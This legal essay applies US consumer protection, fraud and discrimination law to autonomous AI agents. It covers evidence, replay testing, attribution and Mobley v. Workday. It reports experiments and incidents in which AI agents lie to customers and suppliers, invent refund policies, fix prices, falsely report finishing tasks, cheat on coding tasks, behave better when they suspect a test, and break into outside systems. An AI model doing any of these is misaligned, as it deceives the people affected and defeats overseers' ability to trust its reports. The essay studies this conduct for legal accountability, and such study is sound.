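# Applying existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination law to autonomous AI agents

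## What the older statutes forbid and the questions an AI agent raises

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead or unfairly injure the people they sell to. Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and landlords to treat people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. In the United States, legislatures wrote most of these laws between 1914 and 1990, with human sales staff, personnel managers and loan officers in mind. Businesses now hand part of that work to AI agents, which answer customers, screen job applicants and make purchases. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for that would plainly be illegal if an employee did it. Whether the older statutes then apply to the business depends on what the agent did, who is legally responsible for it, and what each statute requires a plaintiff to prove.

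### What an AI agent is and who stands behind one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, using software or buying things, with little step-by-step human direction. Many agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, such a model can draft a travel itinerary, but a person has to read the draft and act on it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that this reduces the harm a bad answer can do. An agent, by contrast, repeatedly takes in information, acts through its tools and observes what changed.

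Computer scientists have not settled on one definition of an AI agent, and lawmakers are writing their own. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would cover consumer-facing programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools on their own to complete a task, according to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, The Regulatory Review's survey of recent legal scholarship.

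The goals people give an AI agent are nearly always incomplete. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent should not do when told to "book me a cheap flight", so the agent has to fill the gaps, and may do so badly. Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI agent that its developer, deployer and user did not intend and would not approve of.

The developer trains the model, and the vendor builds a product on it. The deployer is the business that puts the product into use, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. One company can fill several of these roles, and a large technology firm may fill all four. Any of these parties can shape what an agent does, often without the others knowing. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

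It is uncertain how far the law reaches beyond the deployer to the companies that supplied the tool. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, obtained an order against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing service that could generate reviews in bulk. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), speaking as director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explained that it did so because, among other gaps, the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that any customer would use the service to break the law.

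The word "agent" has a different meaning in agency law, where it refers to a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent does not agree to anything, and Riedl and Desai note that nobody can discipline it with a lawsuit or a prison sentence.

### What the laws forbid

The table lists the main federal and state laws at issue. The text below it defines disparate treatment and disparate impact, two terms from discrimination law that appear in the last column.

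| Law | What it forbids | Whom it protects | Who may sue | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce | Consumers | The FTC only | Not for a violation; knowledge matters for some penalties and refunds |
| State laws against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP laws) | Much the same, in wording that varies by state | Consumers | State attorneys general and, generally, harmed consumers | Usually not; wilful or knowing conduct can raise damages |
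| Common-law fraud | A knowing falsehood, meant to induce reliance, that causes loss | Anyone who relies on the falsehood | The victim | Yes |
| Federal wire fraud statute | A scheme to get money or property by false pretences, using interstate electronic communication | Anyone whose money or property the scheme targets | Federal prosecutors | Yes, intent to defraud |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Applicants and employees | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Justice Department against state and local governments, and individuals who have first filed a charge | For disparate treatment, yes; for disparate impact, no |
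| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Job discrimination because of age | Applicants and employees aged 40 or over | The EEOC, and individuals who have first filed a charge | As under Title VII, but courts disagree on whether outside applicants can claim disparate impact |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, employment title | Job discrimination because of disability, including refusal of reasonable accommodation | Qualified applicants and employees with disabilities | As under Title VII | Not always; a test that screens out disabled people can be unlawful without it |
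| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Discrimination in lending by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance | People who apply for or hold credit | Federal regulators, the Justice Department and applicants | For disparate treatment, yes; whether disparate impact counts is in dispute |
| Fair Housing Act | Discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, family status or disability | Buyers, renters and home borrowers | The housing department, the Justice Department and the people harmed | For disparate treatment, yes; for disparate impact, no |

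In a policy statement it still uses, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. The agency therefore does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

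Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. An employer that tells a screening agent to reject women engages in disparate treatment. If the agent instead rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their work history, and this excludes many more women than men, the employer may face a disparate impact claim even though nobody told the agent to consider sex.

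The last column of the table matters most for AI agents, because an agent can produce a false statement or a skewed shortlist that no human knew about. Fraud law fits that situation badly. According to Open Casebook, a collection of free law-school textbooks, a victim suing for consumer fraud under the common law had to prove that the seller knowingly made a false statement and meant to defraud, and that the victim relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. State UDAP laws let attorneys general sue without proving intent or reliance. Legislatures later let consumers sue too, generally with the same advantages. They had human sellers in mind, whose intent is also hard to prove, but the change also suits claims against sellers that use software.

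A survey in The Regulatory Review argues that existing legal frameworks do not account for autonomous agents, in part because tort law traditionally requires "a clear causal link between human intent and harmful outcomes". That is a fair description of fraud, but not of Section 5, most UDAP claims or disparate impact. It is too strong even for tort law, since a person can be negligent without intending harm. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, whose work the survey summarises, argues that AI agents call for targeted refinements of tort law, not a general overhaul. The statutes in the table give his view some support, at least on intent.

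Intent can matter, however, when an enforcer seeks money. According to the FTC's summary of its powers (2025), a company that breaks one of the agency's trade regulation rules owes civil penalties only if it knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that its act was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. To win refunds for consumers after an administrative order, the agency must show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It does not have to show this when it seeks redress for the breach of a trade regulation rule.

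The FTC also cannot use Section 5 against banks, federal credit unions, common carriers or airlines, according to the statute's text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It could not, for example, use the section against an airline whose AI agent misled passengers. Other regulators oversee those industries.

State consumer protection laws vary, so a claim that succeeds in one state may fail in another on the same facts. *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*, a chapter of a legal treatise, sorts most state statutes into two groups: "Little FTC Acts", which copy Section 5, and versions of a model law, the Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Many date from the wave of consumer activism that began in the mid-1960s, and legislatures often worded them broadly. According to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a survey of all fifty states, some states allow triple the actual damages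 or punitive damages for a wilful or knowing violation. In *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, nonetheless found significant gaps or weaknesses in almost every state's statute.

### Five fact patterns

Most harms that involve an AI agent fall into one of five patterns, and which laws apply depends largely on the pattern.

*A company misdescribes its agent.* Here people make the false statement about the agent, usually in advertising. The FTC's complaint against Air AI alleges that the company advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives, and that buyers did not earn the promised profits or even recover what they had paid. Its complaint against Workado concerned a detector of AI-written text, not an agent, but the same reasoning applies. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, while its internal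 tests on non-academic writing found 53.2%. An investigator in such a case compares the company's claim with measured performance and may never need to know why the system performed as it did.

The FTC has proposed extending this reasoning to companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. In a draft policy statement, open for comment until July 31, 2026, it argued that these companies may be deceiving customers who expect objective answers.

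*An agent misleads customers.* The false statement is in the agent's own output, so customers can be misled even if all of the business's advertising is accurate. Riedl and Desai cite a chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The business may not learn of the false statement until a customer complains.

Anti-discrimination statutes apply when an agent selects among people, such as when an employer uses one to rank applicants, a lender to assess borrowers, or a landlord to screen tenants. Discrimination is often invisible in any single decision but shows up when someone compares how groups fared.

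Consumer law and discrimination law may conflict. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, a law firm's account of the same FTC draft, discusses companies that alter AI outputs to avoid disparate impact liability under Colorado's AI statute. It reports the agency's position that complying with the state law would be no defence to a federal deception claim. The agency is claiming preemption, meaning that federal law displaces conflicting state law, but a proposed policy statement does not settle that claim.

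*An agent buys for a consumer.* One shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai also imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and chooses the $450 offer because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Much consumer law relies on sellers disclosing information for a human to read, but when an agent makes the purchase, a human may not have read any of it.

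*An agent harms outsiders.* The injured person may have had no dealings with anyone behind the agent. Riedl and Desai repeat a hypothetical by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain in which a student asks an agent how to get out of a boring lecture and the agent phones in a bomb threat. Riedl and Desai think safety training makes overtly harmful plans like this increasingly unlikely. If one happened anyway, the people in the lecture hall would not have bought or applied for anything, so most of the laws in the table would have little to apply to.

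A person who deliberately uses an agent to cheat others may fit any of these patterns, but this problem is more familiar because there is a human intent to prove. Cases in which nobody wanted the result are harder.

### The refund example

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses a customer service agent that a vendor built on another company's model. The retailer tells the agent to cut refund costs, but nobody instructs it to lie. Of 10,000 customers entitled to a refund averaging $40, the agent falsely tells 1,200 that the deadline has passed.

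The retailer is the deployer, the employee who wrote the instruction is the user, and all 1,200 customers are third parties who deal with the agent. The distinction matters because developers commonly train models to be honest, and Riedl and Desai describe honesty in this sense as giving accurate information without misleading *the user*. They complain that computer science has paid too little attention to third parties.

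The retailer owed the 10,000 customers about $400,000. If the 1,200 were owed the average amount and all gave up, the retailer kept $48,000 that belonged to them. Few people would go to court alone over $40, so the case depends on the FTC, a state attorney general or a class action. Section 5 and the UDAP laws fit the case best. Fraud would be hard to prove because no person is known to have lied. The employment, lending and housing statutes do not cover refunds on shop purchases, even if the agent had turned away older customers more often.

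The UK's Competition and Markets Authority discusses a similar case in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), in which an agent that processes refunds does not always take account of a shop's extended returns policy. It advises that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, checking time limits in particular, and that the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions if it finds a problem.

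### The order of questions

An investigator first has to establish what happened, because several explanations fit the same 1,200 messages. The agent may have read an outdated returns policy, miscounted the days, or produced false deadlines because refusing refunds lowered the figure that the retailer told it to lower. The agent's logs and instructions may show which explanation is correct. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions in writing, and Open Casebook notes that state attorneys general can obtain documents without a judge's approval.

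Another question is who is legally responsible for the agent's act. Customers dealt with the retailer, but the vendor designed the agent and the developer trained the model. Under British guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. In American law, the answer depends on agency law and the wording of each statute.

Next the investigator asks what state of mind the relevant law requires and whether any person had it. This step may decide a fraud case, but it usually matters little for a Section 5 violation, which generally does not require intent.

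The legal test applies only after that. It is whether the messages were deceptive or unfair or, where an agent selects among people, whether the selection was discriminatory. A false deadline looks like an easy case of deception, though the retailer may reply that the correct date was on its website all along.

The last step is the remedy. A court or agency might order the retailer to stop, repay the customers or pay a penalty. These remedies don't all require the same proof, so facts established at the start can also affect which ones are available. For example, if the logs show that a manager read fifty of the false messages in the first week and left the agent running, a fraud claim becomes plausible, and in some states the customers could ask for three times what they lost.

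## Establishing what the agent did

To find out why the agent in the refund example gave 1,200 customers a false deadline, an investigator needs records of what people told the agent and what it then did. Sometimes the investigator also has to rerun the agent under changed conditions.

### The records and who holds them

An AI agent can leave far more evidence than a human employee, because it works by reading and writing text, all of which software can store. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on tort liability, Yao (2026) proposes using the interaction log as the main evidence, because it lets a court find the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about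 $31,000. A full log would show when the agent went from seeking meetings to promising payment, and whether it ever asked him to approve the sponsorship.

In practice "the log" is several records, and different companies hold them.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | What the deployer's staff asked for | Deployer | Staff overwrite them |
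| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation | Targets, prohibitions and rules that customers never see | Vendor or deployer | Someone edits it and keeps no old copy |
| Model version | Which model wrote the messages | Developer and vendor | The developer retires the model |
| Tool calls, the agent's requests to other software | What the agent looked up, changed or paid | Vendor, and whoever runs the other software | Nobody switched logging on, or the storage period ran out |
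| Messages | What the agent told customers | Deployer, vendor and the customers | Routine deletion |
| Written reasoning | The steps the model wrote before it answered | Developer or vendor | Nobody stored it, or only a summary survives |
| Human approvals | Who allowed an action, and when | Deployer | The system records a click but not what the person saw |
| Earlier warnings, such as test results and complaints | Who knew of a problem before the harm | All of them, separately | Complaints sit in different departments, and staff leave |

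An agent may also be able to change its own records. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to email, chat and files. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions, long-term memory and daily logs as ordinary text files, all of which the agent can edit. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software prompts the agent to save whatever is important, then compresses the earlier part. An investigator who copies the files a month after the harm may therefore find different instructions from those in force on the day. Storing a copy where the agent cannot write avoids this problem.

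Several agents in the study also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A message that reads "your refund is on its way" is therefore good evidence of what the agent told the customer, but it takes the payment system's records to establish whether the agent paid the refund.

### Alabama's demand to OpenAI

In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general used the state's consumer protection statute to demand records from OpenAI, after the company's models broke into outside computer systems during testing in July. The *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum* contains sixteen requests. Several require OpenAI to explain how it discovered the break-ins, which employees were involved and what losses anyone suffered, and to identify every network, account, credential and device that played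 a part. OpenAI must also describe the safety measures around the test in detail and hand over all materials on the unreleased model it was testing.

Other requests cover the period before July. The state wants the name of every employee, officer or agent who raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, with the related documents. It also wants documents on other break-ins by OpenAI's models and any notes that models apparently left for later versions of themselves, along with what the company did about them. A company that had ignored similar incidents would find it harder to claim that the July one was a surprise.

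None of the sixteen requests mentions system prompts, tool calls or written reasoning. These records probably fall under the demand for "all Documents" on the testing, since the subpoena defines a document as any record, however stored. An enforcer writing to a small retailer would still benefit from listing them, because the staff collecting the documents may think only of emails and memos and never ask the vendor for its logs.

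The instructions on lost material may be as useful as the requests. OpenAI must produce the current and earlier versions of each document. If it has destroyed anything, it must identify who did so, when, how and why. From now on, it must not discard anything relevant and must report any loss immediately. In the refund example, the rule on earlier versions would matter most for the system prompt, because the vendor might well have rewritten it as soon as customers complained.

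### Agents that deceive without an instruction to do so

An agent told to cut costs may invent a deadline, and some agents have behaved similarly in experiments. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, and had 20 models each manage a simulated vending machine for a year. The agents started with $500 and a goal of maximising profit. Their instructions neither told them to cut legal or ethical corners nor told them not to. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that the agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices with rivals.

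The agents also paid a fee for the text they generated, so deliberating cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that they first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Such a refusal costs the customer as much as an invented policy does, but it can be made without a false statement, so an investigator should count the two separately.

Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, attributes a May 2026 study of commercial simulations to New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. In the simulations, agents misrepresented defects, fabricated policies and coordinated prices. These findings match the Harvard findings so closely that they probably come from the same research. Nair adds that the agents "were developing internal intent", but reasoning logs cannot establish that.

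A false statement may also be a plain mistake, and the Harvard examples do not always rule that out. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark, KnownLieBench, that deals with this directly. It contains 112 customer-service cases in eight areas, including retail refunds. In 64 of them the customer is owed the remedy, and in the other 48 a refusal is correct. Before each conversation, the model gets the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score only the owed cases in which it answers correctly. The same model then serves a simulated customer in three versions of the case:

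- with a private business objective that favours refusal, but no instruction to lie;
- with an explicit instruction to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation;
- with no conflicting incentive, which shows how often the model makes false claims anyway.

A second model reads the transcript and counts a lie only if it can quote the false claim word for word. The test covered eighteen models and more than 18,000 of these conversations. Some models rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others did so in several areas of business. An explicit instruction raised the rate substantially for most models. In five of the eight areas, the most common method was to cite a false policy, as the retailer's agent did. Extra training for honesty lowered the rate of deception, so the result of an inquiry can depend on which version of the model the agent used.

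Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, uses a different test for a lie. It counts a false figure only if the true one was in the text available to the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Each of the three models ran a simulated vending machine alone six times, and all three lied to suppliers. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not obtained. The other supplier then matched the $1.00 price. Opus 5.5 also refused customers refunds, and xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests.

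An agent could make money without lying. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never found it lying. The three new models averaged $14,428 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol), $10,537 (Grok 4.7) and $9,235 (Opus 5.5). A retailer could not easily argue that using a capable agent makes false statements unavoidable.

Lying rates from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers define lying differently. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a sustainability game made dishonest declarations 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. But it counts a declaration as dishonest whenever the agent's next move differs from the one it announced, even if the agent merely changed its plan. Andon Labs' measure would not count a change of plan as a lie.

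Agents have also deceived businesses on a consumer's behalf. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claim deadline had passed. Claude Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the delay on the illness of the user's mother, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete a bank's identity checks.

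Evidence from real shops is much thinner. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a 2025 trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small vending business in the company's office. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes a system prompt that instructed the model to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. The business lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts that the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. These errors hurt the owner more than the customers. Newer trials have had hardly any customers whom an agent could deceive. On Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AIs start real businesses, a service that prints funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. For now, almost all the evidence that commercial agents deceive customers without instruction comes from simulations.

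### Rerunning the case

An investigator can adapt the KnownLieBench method to a real dispute by restoring the agent as it was on the day in question, with the same model version, system prompt, returns policy and order records. The investigator then replays a sample of the conversations, first unchanged and then with one thing changed each time.

Suppose the investigator draws 1,000 of the 10,000 refund conversations at random. The agent originally gave a false deadline in 12% of them, so an unchanged replay should produce about 120 false deadlines. The table gives invented results for three possible causes. An outdated policy with a shorter deadline would mislead only customers who wrote after the old deadline but before the new one, so it could also produce a rate of 12%.

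| False deadlines in 1,000 replayed conversations | If the cause is an outdated returns policy | If the cause is a hidden line in the system prompt telling the agent to lie | If the cause is the instruction to cut refund costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 121 | 118 | 120 |
| Current policy supplied | 6 | 117 | 115 |
| Hidden line removed | No such line | 5 | No such line |
| Cost instruction removed | 119 | 116 | 8 |

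The outdated policy leads to an error, the hidden line to instructed deception, and the cost instruction to uninstructed deception. Another check is to ask the agent for the deadline in the disputed cases, giving it the files it had on the day but no customer, cost target or hidden line. An agent that lied will usually answer correctly, while one with an outdated policy will usually get the deadline wrong.

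Some variation is chance, because a model can give different answers to the same text. If the true rate is 12%, about nineteen replays in twenty will produce between 100 and 140 false deadlines. A drop from 120 to 115 is therefore within the range expected from chance, while a drop to 8 is far outside it. Results will often fall between these two. If removing the cost instruction left 60 false deadlines, about half would still need another explanation.

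These comparisons can mislead because deceptive answers may be less stable than honest ones, as they were in tests described by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. Almost any change to the prompt might then reduce the lies a little, even one unrelated to their cause. The investigator should therefore also try an irrelevant edit, such as rewording the agent's greeting, and replay each conversation several times, since one honest answer on a second attempt is weak evidence in the agent's favor.

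To test whether an incentive affected an agent's behavior, it is also better to remove the incentive than to replace it with another. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated online sellers under three kinds of economic pressure. Where the market relied on reputation alone, dishonest sellers' share of profits stayed between about 3% and 4% under all three. Someone who only swapped one pressure for another could wrongly conclude that pressure made no difference.

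Even a clear test result shows how the agent tends to behave across many conversations, but does not prove why a particular customer received a false date. Evidence of a tendency may be enough for an enforcer who alleges a general practice, but a customer with a $40 claim would need the log of their own conversation. If the developer has retired the model, nobody can run the test.

### What written reasoning can prove

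Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can be strong evidence of wrongdoing. In one case, Opus 5.5 made up a price history for a former supplier, and its reasoning shows it calculating lower prices from the real ones. Every price in the email it then sent was between 78% and 80% of the true figure. The email corroborates the reasoning, because an honest slip of memory is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

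An agent's reasoning is weaker evidence when it looks innocent. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39%. In the other transcripts, a reader would have found a plausible explanation that left out the hint.

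The problem persists in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that offered a chance to cheat. Relying on the model's own account of its work, peralice at first mistook some of the cheating flags for errors by the automated grader. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers Fable 5.2 had reported were slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference materially changed what the code did.

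An investigator could instead try to look inside the model. KnownLieBench tested this in a pilot with two models and, in one of them, detected a signal related to the customer's entitlement before the model replied. Yao thinks such techniques are still too immature for a court to rely on. That seems right for a refund dispute, where other evidence is easier to get. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the customer is still in time and that refusing would save money, but then tells the customer that the deadline has passed, the case for deception is strong. If it writes only that the deadline has passed, the investigator has to use the neutral question and the replays to determine whether it was an honest mistake.

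### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often recognise replays and simulations as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. In audits that examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings, the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

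One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. When peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial programming task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if a model behaves this way, a vendor's clean test results before launch are weaker evidence of how it will behave after launch.

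An agent that suspects its shop is simulated can also behave differently in ways that have little to do with honesty. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recognised Andon Labs' vending test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions, placed only small orders, and finished twelfth. Another model might lie more freely if it thought the customers were imaginary. Deception rates in these simulations are therefore poor estimates of how often an agent deceives real people.

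An investigator in the refund case has an advantage over people who run benchmarks, because the investigator knows the rate of false deadlines in the original conversations with real customers. If the unchanged replay produces about 120 false deadlines per 1,000, test awareness is probably not distorting it much. If it produces 20, something differs from the original conditions. The model may be treating the replay as a test, or a memory file may be missing. Until the investigator finds out which, they cannot use the other rows of the table to determine what caused the false deadlines.

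## Deciding whose act it was

Even if the replays show that the instruction to cut refund costs led the agent to write the 1,200 false deadlines, the customers cannot sue the agent and still need a defendant.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

Courts hear claims against legal persons, meaning human beings, companies and other bodies that can own property, owe duties and pay damages. An AI agent is software that somebody owns or licenses. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human legal agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery and spends $150. If the overspend went beyond what the principal had authorised, the legal agent owes the extra $50. An AI agent has no money to pay it, so the loss has to fall on a company or a person.

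American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of agency law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it, and therefore as neither a principal nor a legal agent. This holds even when the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, which seems to cover misaligned behaviour. The drafters qualified this position with the words "at present", and they are very unlikely to have had conversational AI agents in mind. But some states, including Utah and Idaho, have since passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

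In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The tribunal found that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

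The tribunal also had to find Air Canada negligent, and it did, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt could reasonably rely on the chatbot without checking it against another page of the same site. The award was C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but lawyers cite this one widely because few cases deal with the argument directly.

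Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also cite it in *Law at the Speed of AI*, but they still see a "legal attribution gap". Technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it then did. The gap could be wide where agents from several companies work together towards one result. In the refund example it hardly exists, because the customers wrote to the retailer and received an answer in the retailer's name.

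### Instrument or employee

A court can connect the retailer to the messages in two ways. On the instrument view, the retailer made the statements itself, using software as it might use a printed notice or a recorded announcement. On the employee view, the agent is in the position of a member of staff, and the retailer is vicariously liable, meaning it is legally responsible for someone else's wrong.

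Contract law adopted the instrument view before large language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. According to the official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and the intention that a contract requires comes from how people programmed and used the machine. The commentary also covers the possibility of programs that act autonomously, and leaves courts free to adapt the definition to them.

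The Act resolves the objection that no human agreed to a deal, but it has no rule on whether a message was true. If the retailer's agent had offered a customer an extra month to return a coat, the retailer could not escape the promise just because no employee had seen it. The false deadlines raise a different problem. The customers still had a right to their refunds, but the wrong statements from the retailer's software persuaded them not to use it.

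Treating the agent as an employee takes more steps. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for an employee's tort if it has the right to control the manner and means of the work and the employee was acting within the scope of employment. The retailer clearly has that right, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch the agent off. The agent also seems to have acted within the scope of employment, because answering refund requests is its job and the false deadlines saved the retailer money. An employer can be liable even for an employee who breaks its rules while trying to serve it. The tort itself is harder to establish because software owes no duties to customers, so a court has to ask whether the messages would have been wrongful if a clerk had sent them.

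The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also compares an AI agent to an employee in its 2026 guidance. It uses the comparison to tell managers what to expect and does not claim that an agent is an employee. The guidance is not law, but a retailer that sells in Britain has good reason to follow it, because the authority can enforce consumer law without going to court and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

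Both views make the retailer responsible for the false deadlines, but they differ when an agent acts far outside its job. Suppose the refund agent began sending customers' phone numbers to a stranger. An employee who did this for private reasons would probably be outside the scope of employment, so the employer would not be vicariously liable, though it might be liable for careless supervision. The instrument view treats the agent as a tool, which has no private reasons, so the conduct remains the retailer's. For many torts, a plaintiff would still have to prove that the retailer had been careless with the agent.

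Treating the agent as an employee helps plaintiffs where a law requires knowledge or intent, because the law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. If the agent is only a tool, plaintiffs have to show that one of the people involved with it had the required knowledge.

### Mobley v. Workday

An agent's conduct is harder to attribute to a company that supplied it. The American case that has gone furthest on this question concerns hiring.

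Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every application failed, often within minutes and before anyone at the employer had opened his file. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that in February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it.

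Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 she allowed the amended case to proceed. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin read those words to cover an outside company to which an employer has delegated a traditional employer function, such as rejecting applicants. The complaint alleged that Workday's customers had delegated that function to Workday's tools. Mobley had received some rejection emails in the middle of the night, which made it plausible that no person had decided to reject him.

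It made no difference to Lin that software did the work. In an earlier case, a court had held a benefits administrator liable as an employer's agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. Lin pointed out that if Workday were right, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculation. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject anyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Without a claim against the vendor, it seemed nobody would be liable for it if the employer didn't know.

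Not every software company becomes an agent under this ruling. If an employer sorts its workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet software took no part in the decision, and neither did the email provider that delivers the rejections. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because employment agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left the disparate impact claims.

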